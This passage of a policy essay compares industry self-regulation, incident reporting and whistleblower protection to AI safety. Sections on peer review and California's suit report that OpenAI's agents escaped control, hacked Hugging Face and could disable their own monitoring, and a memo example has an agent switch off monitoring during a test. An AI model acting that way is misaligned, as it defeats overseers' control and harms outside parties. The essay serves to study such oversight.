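The timing helps separate these explanations. Government figures show that reactors produced 58 percent of their maximum output in 1985, 66 percent in 1990, 77 percent in 1995 and 88 percent in 2000, so more than half of the improvement came before the first sale. But INPO was already about six years old in 1985, when output was still low. It may have needed a decade to change how plants worked, or the industry may have learned from experience without it.

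Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. A well-run plant breaks down less often, but a manager can also raise output by postponing a repair. The figures are consistent with Rees's conclusion but do not prove it.

### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that the American public blamed chemical companies in general, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

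The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody checked these reports independently. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

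King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The number of companies in the programme grew from 130 to 160. King and Lenox used the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government, weighting more dangerous chemicals more heavily. They then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally produce, and compared this with what each plant reported.

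Companies that joined the programme in 1990 tended to be dirtier than similar companies that did not. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the average yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

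They are cautious about saying that membership made companies worse. When they followed the same companies over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members might also have reported their early emissions more fully than others did. But none of their tests found that the programme helped its members improve faster.

### Pollution, accidents and certification

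As with the banks that chose strong risk officers, the companies that joined may already have differed from the rest. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose Dow joins because of local pressure on its plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana then enters the programme too, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme should give a more accurate estimate of the programme's effect. The method fails if Dow also uses in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, though statistical tests found no sign of this.

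The published 2013 version covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft, with fewer plants and a different measure of pollution, found no significant effect on average. The exact figure is therefore less reliable than the conclusion that the programme did not reduce pollution.

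One explanation is that membership substituted for improvement. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after Bhopal, and less again after Responsible Care began. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation even though its members did not pollute less, which gives legislators good reason to be wary when an industry offers to regulate itself.

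The results for accidents look better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, which matched each member plant with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

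The larger estimate is hard to believe because it implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, when plants outside it had only 1.12. The effect is also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a fairly weak standard, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A smaller reduction is still plausible.

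They suggest that the programme made top managers focus on safety. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, and leading companies pressed others to follow the codes at quarterly regional meetings. Focusing on safety costs a company fairly little, and fewer accidents save it money on insurance and lawsuits. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often requires new equipment, and much of the pollution was legal. On this account, peer pressure works best when it reminds managers to do something that already benefits the company.

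If so, AI developers would probably respond well to peer pressure to protect their models from theft, since a theft would hurt them directly. It would do less to make them delay a profitable model that might harm strangers.

From 2005, the chemical association required its members to get outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no clear effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. Accidents are rare enough that the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. But the certifiers mainly examined management systems,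 much as PIP's certifier did, so a small effect would not be surprising.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. Members are mostly large companies that may have been safer anyway, so this figure does not show that the programme or the certification helped.

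### Which differences mattered

Companies in both industries shared a reputation that a disaster had damaged. That can explain why each industry set up a common body, but it cannot by itself explain why one body seems to have worked better than the other.

The remaining differences all favoured INPO. It had few enough members (27, according to an older NRC document) for each chief executive to know the others. Nuclear operators mostly had local monopolies, so they seldom competed for customers and could show one another their problems. INPO's inspectors had run reactors, whereas chemical companies inspected themselves. INPO could also turn to what Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a regulator with the power to close a plant.

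King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge. Short and Toffel's finding about close attention from regulators supports this. But comparing two industries cannot show whether the regulator mattered more than the skilled inspectors, the small membership or the lack of competition, because the nuclear industry had all four. The later history of Responsible Care suggests only that adding this kind of certification is not enough.

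The contrast between INPO and Responsible Care may also be smaller than it looks, because INPO's reputation is based largely on safety and reliability, while Responsible Care's bad reputation is based mostly on pollution. Responsible Care may have made some progress on accidents, which are closer to INPO's purpose, without serious penalties.

### Peer review among AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models for biological and cyber risks, and it has supported a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025, its members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

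This work could help internal safety teams, because a researcher who learns how another company's safeguard failed can check her own before someone attacks it. Three Mile Island's operators might have used a warning from a plant in Ohio in the same way. But the work does not include inspecting members, grading them or reporting them to a regulator.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2005 | Leading AI developers |
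| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, through reputation and shared liability | Yes, through reputation | Probably, through public opinion and new laws |
| Number of companies | 27 INPO members | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 companies | Six in the Forum by 2024, and about a dozen with safety frameworks |
| Inspection by peers | Experienced staff from other plants | None required | None through the Forum |
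| Penalty for poor performance | A low grade seen by other chief executives, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Expulsion, which the association had not used | None set by the Forum |
| Regulator in the background | Can close a plant | Enforced the law but not the code | Mostly fines in the US; the EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Competition for the same customers | Rare until the late 1990s | Common | Intense |

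AI developers are few enough for peer pressure to work, and they have some reason to fear one another's accidents. The White House Accord and the promises to host outside assessors suggest this, since they all came soon after the hacking by OpenAI's agents. An accident could also benefit competitors if customers switched to them, but this does not always happen. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

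Competition is the biggest obstacle to peer review. An engineer from a rival company who studies how a developer monitors its agents may learn how to build better agents. She might exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's release, or overlook one because the competitor will inspect her own company next year. INPO kept operating after electricity markets opened to competition, which is mildly encouraging. But power plants all sell the same electricity, whereas AI developers compete on the technology that inspectors would see.

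A peer review could avoid some of this by covering monitoring, incident response and the quality of dangerous-capability tests, but not how the company trains its models. The reviewing body's permanent staff should lead each visit and decide the grade, with safety researchers from other developers as advisers. The grade should go to the other companies' chief executives and to the company's independent board committee.

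Peer review would take little of a safety team's time. If six developers each received one two-week visit a year from ten researchers, each developer would need to lend 20 staff-weeks a year. That is about 2 percent of a 20-person safety team's working time, not counting time spent preparing for its own inspection. The researchers would bring back ideas from other companies, so the loss to discretionary work could easily be smaller than the time spent on visits.

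A legislature would have to make clear that antitrust law allows developers to agree on safety standards and penalise members who break them. It would also need to give the reviewing body an authority to which it could report serious faults that a company refuses to fix. Apart from the European Union's power to withdraw a model, AI regulators have few powers comparable to closing a reactor. INPO's confidential grades were tolerable partly because the NRC inspected the same plants. If AI developers kept their grades confidential and no regulator examined their models, the public would have no way to tell whether the reviews worked like INPO's inspections or like Responsible Care's reports.

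## Protecting staff who report problems or speak to outsiders

Nuclear plants can show their faults to INPO's inspectors partly because INPO keeps the grades confidential. AI safety teams also depend on staff writing down the faults they find so that they can be fixed. But courts and regulators can demand a company's records, and an honest account of a fault may become the best evidence against the company.

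### How legal exposure discourages testing

Suppose a researcher writes a memo reporting that an AI agent switched off part of its monitoring during a test. If the agent later harms someone, a court can order the company to hand over the memo. The memo would help prove that the company knew about the danger, which usually makes its legal position worse.

The company's lawyers can foresee this and may ask staff to discuss such findings by phone, or to send drafts to a lawyer first, because the law protects confidential requests for legal advice (though not the facts in them). Researchers then write less and choose vaguer words, and the engineers who could repair the monitoring hear about the problem late or not at all. Eventually a manager may ask whether the company needs to run the test.

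He could decide against the test even if it were free. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a fault that the test would reveal and that would cost $5 million to fix. If it isn't fixed, the fault has a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of damage. A company that knew about the fault would have to pay for all of the damage, but one that never looked would pay only $30 million on average, because its victims would find negligence harder to prove. Testing and fixing any fault found would therefore cost the company $500,000 on average, compared with $300,000 for not testing.

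| What the company does | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Does not test | 10% × 10% × $30 million = $0.3 million |
| Tests, and fixes the fault if it finds one | 10% × $5 million = $0.5 million |
| Tests, and ignores the fault if it finds one | 10% × 10% × $100 million = $1 million |

The company saves $200,000 on average by skipping the test. If it had to pay the full $100 million whether or not it had tested, skipping the test would cost $1 million on average, and testing and fixing would be cheapest. A law that penalises companies for what they knew therefore also has to penalise them for failing to find out. SB 53 does this for tests that a developer promises in its safety framework, but not for discretionary tests, which are therefore the easiest to drop.

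Legal exposure can also help safety staff by giving managers a reason to act on written warnings, since they know a court may later ask how they responded. It is unclear which effect is stronger at AI developers. A sensible standard would try to make researchers less likely to stay silent without weakening managers' reason to act.

### Aviation's reporting system

American aviation has dealt with this conflict for fifty years. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

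The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the programme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report and sometimes call the person who sent it. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form that names the sender, and add many of the reports to a public database.

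Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to take action against anybody. It may still learn about the same mistake from radar or a witness and record a violation. In that case, it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter meets these conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
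- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent her report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Reports about crimes and accidents get neither protection, and NASA passes them on with names attached. A pilot can therefore safely report mishearing an instruction and flying at the wrong altitude, but not flying drunk.

NASA has received well over a million reports. People choose whether to send one, so the database can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, and flying has become safer for many reasons besides this system. But the system does collect information about near misses that people would otherwise have good reason to hide.

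*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers report near misses as well as actual harm. It notes that the AI Incident Database, which contains more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harm from systems already in use. Developers would send information about risks, incidents and safeguards to government, other developers and independent experts, but would share details of how they train models only with government. A developer would receive the others' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to take part.

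Anonymity would be much harder to preserve than in aviation, because readers could often guess which of a dozen developers a report described. Current AI law also mainly penalises companies, so immunity for individual researchers would not change the advice company lawyers give, and the developer would need some protection too. SB 53 keeps incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports out of California's public records, but it does not prevent the state from using a company's report to seek a penalty against that company.

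### Environmental audits and the danger of sheltering negligence

Environmental law in the United States protects companies in two ways. An audit privilege lets a company keep its internal environmental audit out of court, and immunity waives or reduces the penalty for violations it discloses. Oregon enacted the first state audit privilege in 1993, and many states followed with privilege, immunity or both.

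The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed privilege because it encourages secrecy. Its Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, offers lower penalties instead. To qualify, a company must normally disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. If the company found the violation through systematic auditing, the EPA drops the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness, but can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Companies get no reduction for violations they found through monitoring that the law already required, so the policy mainly rewards discretionary work.

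*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities used this policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations if regulators had recently inspected or taken action against them, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Inspected facilities may also have had more violations to disclose. Still, the finding suggests that immunity works best alongside enforcement, since a company that doesn't expect to be caught gains little by confessing.

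One objection to immunity is that it shelters negligence. A careless company could confess every few months and never be penalized, and a privilege could deprive the company's victims of the evidence they need to sue. Some evidence supports a milder version of this objection. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that companies mostly used the EPA's policy to disclose minor violations, such as missing paperwork, whereas the agency's own inspectors found more serious ones.

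The EPA answers most of the objection by refusing to reduce penalties for violations that were repeated, that caused serious harm, or that the government or another outsider had already found. A company that discloses a violation but doesn't fix it also loses the reduction. In a later study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile begun to inspect these facilities less. That seems to have been justified on average, but it would give a dishonest company a reason to confess to a minor violation.

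### Reporting under SB 53 and European law

The table compares how whistleblower laws in California and the EU protect people who report their own company. California's rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the state's older labour law. The EU's rules come from its Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

| Question | California | European Union |
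| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection? | All employees who report a violation of law. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants, former staff, shareholders and board members, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a report |
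| What may they report? | A violation, such as a broken safety framework or a misleading statement. Covered employees may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely breaches and attempts to hide them |
| To whom? | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The company's internal channel, a national authority or the EU's AI Office. The public only in limited cases, such as imminent danger |
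| What must the recipient do? | Large developers must run an anonymous channel for covered employees, update the reporter monthly and inform officers and directors quarterly | Acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months |
| What happens after retaliation? | The employee can sue, ask for an immediate court order and recover lawyers' fees. The state can fine the company up to $10,000 | National law must provide interim relief and full compensation |

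Both systems make it easier for a dismissed employee to win. Under SB 53, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to issue an immediate order must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues. These provisions probably matter more than the fine, which is far too small to deter a large developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

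The institute also doubts that many people will know whether they can use the law. "Covered employee" could mean anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. A researcher can rarely tell whether a danger would reach the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. She can use the anonymous channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for her belief. If she sends a sincere but poorly supported report and is identified, she may have no claim under SB 53.

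Suppose the researcher who wrote the memo about monitoring wants to report the fault to the Attorney General. She would struggle to show that it could kill 50 people. But if the company promised in its framework that the monitoring works during tests, she can report that the company broke its promise, and so can any other employee. A vague framework therefore leaves staff with less to report, as well as requiring less of the company.

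California's protections leave out many of the people who test models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed contractors, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, outside evaluators have no protection either. European law covers contractors, and it can protect a reporter from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed she had to reveal the information. An employee in San Francisco could write to the AI Office, but she would probably still have to rely on American law if her employer fired her.

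Neither system lists private evaluators such as METR among those staff may report to, even though developers increasingly expect safety staff to speak to such organisations as part of their work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They believe the company punished them for promoting safety or for working with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and denies dismissing them for raising concerns.

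The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, the researchers had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it to detect misbehaviour. Balesni wanted developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read. He says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

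Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers a week later.

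The researchers say they were given different reasons for their firing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

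All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated with board members and executives about their outside contacts.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They added that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once. It told The Wall Street Journal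 that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the company's 9 October statement "was not more specific", and OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal's account later that month also reported the phones and the Signal messages, but it did not include those missing facts. It mentions no lawsuit by the researchers or outside review of OpenAI's investigation.

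Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a messaging rule and also annoy executives with her views, and managers may enforce the rule against her when they would have overlooked the same violation by someone else. Outsiders can't tell whether safety advocacy affected the decision to dismiss her without knowing whether OpenAI also dismissed other employees who had used Signal for work or kept access they no longer needed.

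A lawsuit under SB 53 by one of the three might bring out the evidence. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive could count as a protected report if the executive had authority over him and Balesni had reasonable cause to believe that the new designs posed a catastrophic danger. Such cause would be hard to show for a model nobody had built. His messages to Greenblatt would not count, because Greenblatt was neither a public authority nor an OpenAI manager.

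The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR on 16 November. Korbak also says that former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is harder to check, and he is not a neutral witness, but such fear would be a natural reaction. OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with outsiders or a mistake with email, and they may not know exactly what those colleagues did wrong.

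A cautious employee would conclude that she should use only approved channels and get permission in writing. That would be reasonable, and it would also protect the company's secrets. Disappearing messages, which Korbak describes as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, can leave an innocent person unable to prove what she wrote. But a more frightened employee would stop talking to evaluators, and no rule about messaging apps would persuade her to start again.

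### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

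The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53, although a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

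California is asking a court to order changes to how OpenAI works, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

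No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major developer has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The state relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during tests, a count that OpenAI itself gave the state. Attorney General Rob Bonta then called the Hugging Face hack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure refers to cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The suit also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable their own monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

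A researcher who counted those losses of control has seen her company's opponent use the count in court. She may wonder whether to define "loss of control" more narrowly next time, and a lawyer may suggest that she do so. Someone who published the finding about supervision did what a safety team should do, and the state is using that finding as evidence against her employer.

However, the complaint also faults OpenAI for recording and revealing too little. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned about the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI could not have hidden the attack by staying silent, because Hugging Face had already found it. OpenAI also relies on openness in its defence. Its spokesman cited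 the company's technical and independent reports as proof that it takes the problem seriously.

Staff could therefore learn either lesson, and the outcome of the case will probably influence which. If the court is more lenient because of honest reports and harsher because of missing records, lawyers will have less reason to discourage memos. If it just adds up the incidents OpenAI admitted, other developers will be tempted to count fewer.

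Bonta's office, which is suing OpenAI, has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California law protects employees who report violations to that office, so it may now be the safest outsider for an OpenAI researcher to speak to.

### Terms a standard should settle

A standard should begin by stating which outside contacts are allowed. The developer could give its staff a list of approved evaluators, the channels for reaching them and the subjects that are off limits. Anthropic has done some of this by telling staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Anything not listed as off limits should be permitted, because a researcher who has to ask about each conversation will have fewer of them. Staff should never need permission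 to contact a regulator.

The company should keep a record of these conversations on its own systems, which would protect both sides in a dispute. If it wants to dismiss someone in a safety role for communicating with an outsider, it should tell her in writing what she disclosed, when, and which rule she broke. The independent board committee could then check the evidence and compare her treatment with that of other staff. The notice and review need not be public, so they would not expose trade secrets or private employment matters. The same protection should cover contractors and the evaluators.

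Protected records should include reports of near misses, written objections and the results of tests the company wasn't required to run. A regulator could promise not to use such a report as evidence for a penalty if the company sent it within 10 days, as pilots must. A separate public body with no power to fine anyone should receive the reports, for the same reason that NASA, rather than the FAA, receives pilots' reports. The protection should cover the report but not the facts in it, so an investigator could still demand the AI agents' activity logs and interview witnesses.

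This protection would not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the attack harmed another company. Some of the other losses of control might qualify, if they stayed inside OpenAI and the company reported them promptly. A figure that OpenAI gave only after the state began to investigate would not qualify, just as the EPA gives no credit for a disclosure that follows an inspection.

Some duties should remain enforceable no matter what a company reports. It must run the tests it has promised, preserve its records, tell the truth to the public and the regulator, report serious incidents on time, fix dangerous faults once it knows about them, and compensate people it harms. Immunity should never cover deliberate violations, repeated violations that the company failed to correct, or retaliation against the employee who wrote the report.

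## Measuring whether a standard displaces internal safety work

A government that sets such terms will want to know whether they strengthened the safety team or only added to its work. Surgery is a useful place to start because researchers have studied the same safety practice in hospitals that adopted it voluntarily and in places where the government required it.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, they confirm who the patient is and what operation she needs, check that she has had antibiotics, and count the sponges.

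*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. At each hospital, a local researcher led the project with management's support. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent, and the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

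Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals reported that staff used the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010.

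Scotland also made the checklist mandatory, between 2008 and 2010, but gave hospitals much more help. Staff received training, local nurses or doctors led the work, and operating theatres displayed charts of how often each team used the checklist. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, examined 6.8 million hospital admissions that included an operation from 2000 to 2014. The death rate fell from 0.76 to 0.46 percent. It had barely changed before 2008. If that earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 0.72 percent in 2014, so they estimated a reduction of about 37 percent. Death rates among patients who had no operation did not improve.

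### Why the results differ

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, suspects that many teams in Ontario never really used it. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he points out that British hospitals reported almost universal adoption after a mandate, but observers saw staff follow the critical steps in only 9 percent of cases. Ontario did not require team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used some special intervention or educational programme. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that adopted it late.

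Ontario's patients also had less to gain. The sample included many eye operations and other minor procedures, and the death rate was already less than half that in the original trial. At the trial's four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. But complications at those hospitals fell significantly, so low risk explains only part of the difference.

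Urbach and colleagues may also have measured too early, since their three months of results began three months after adoption. Gawande says that deaths in American veterans' hospitals took three months to begin falling and then fell every quarter for a year. This argument is awkward for the checklist's supporters, because Haynes and colleagues started collecting their results in the first week of use. Gawande answers that a few operating rooms with eager leaders can change in weeks, but a whole province can't. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

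Gawande adds, correctly, that the Ontario study had too little data to detect a modest benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. The checklist may well have saved lives in Ontario, but it almost certainly did not halve deaths.

The original trial had no comparison hospitals, so it may overstate the checklist's effect. People often work more carefully when they know that someone is studying them. At one hospital, staff already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94 percent of patients before the checklist was introduced, and this rate did not change. The hospital's complication rate still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The team discussions may have helped, or the cause may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

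*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports a Norwegian trial that dealt with much of this problem. The researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, so the specialties still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that decrease was not statistically significant.

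In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate with Haynes and Gawande, David Urbach and Justin Dimick object that the Norwegian staff knew who was using the checklist and that the main figures leave out operations in which the team did not complete it. The omission seems to matter little, because the reduction was 7.5 percentage points with those operations included and 8.4 without them. Their objection to the evidence from South Carolina is stronger. Hospitals there that finished a voluntary checklist programme had 22 percent fewer deaths, but deaths across the state did not fall measurably. The hospitals that finished may have been the ones ready to improve.

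If Scotland's improvement came from the checklist, then a mandate can work. Ramsay and colleagues accept that they can't show this, because the checklist was part of a wider safety programme. They also had a stake in the answer, since Haynes, Gawande and a Scottish government official were among them. Still, the most likely reading is that a requirement does more good when someone helps staff carry it out than when hospitals only have to report compliance. An AI regulator should expect near-perfect compliance figures whether or not anyone's work has changed.

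None of these researchers recorded what nurses and surgeons stopped doing to make time for the checklist. A study of AI safety teams would have to record what the teams stopped doing to meet a standard.

### How to measure displacement

Measurement should begin at least a year before the standard applies. A researcher from outside the company would list the tasks the standard will require, and the safety team would record how much time it spends on those tasks and on everything else. If recording takes each person 15 minutes a week, a team of eight loses less than one staff-week every three months.

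The researcher then has to choose a comparison, such as a developer that the standard doesn't cover, and record the choice before seeing any results. Otherwise she could try several comparisons and keep the one that supports her view. The two companies should have followed similar trends before the standard, because if one was already expanding its safety team twice as fast as the other, the gap will keep growing with or without the standard.

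A researcher comparing two companies should follow both for at least two years. In the first quarter, staff are learning the new forms and the lawyers are nervous, so the standard will seem to displace more safety work than it usually does. Some losses also take time to appear. A team that stops developing new tests can use its old ones for a while before anyone notices that they no longer work.

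Time records don't show why work stopped. People who have left the company are often the best witnesses because they no longer need a promotion from it. The researcher could ask which projects they dropped, who made the decision, and whether anyone ever asked them to reword a finding. The standard probably displaced a project if three people separately remember abandoning it to write summaries for the state, but probably not if they blame a budget cut. Unhappy people are more likely to leave, so the researcher should also interview a random sample of those who stayed, along with some who left before the standard applied. The company would have to release all of them from any confidentiality agreement that prevents them from answering.

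The table gives an indicator for each thing that a standard can crowd out. Every one of them is open to manipulation.

| What may change | Indicator | How people could game it | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | Share of staff who say in an anonymous survey that they follow up strange results nobody asked them to explain | Managers hint at the right answer, or the least motivated people leave and the average rises | Have an outsider run the survey and include recent leavers |
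| Time | Staff-weeks spent on tasks that no standard requires | Staff relabel required work as research, or the reverse | Compare a random sample of days with calendars and computing records |
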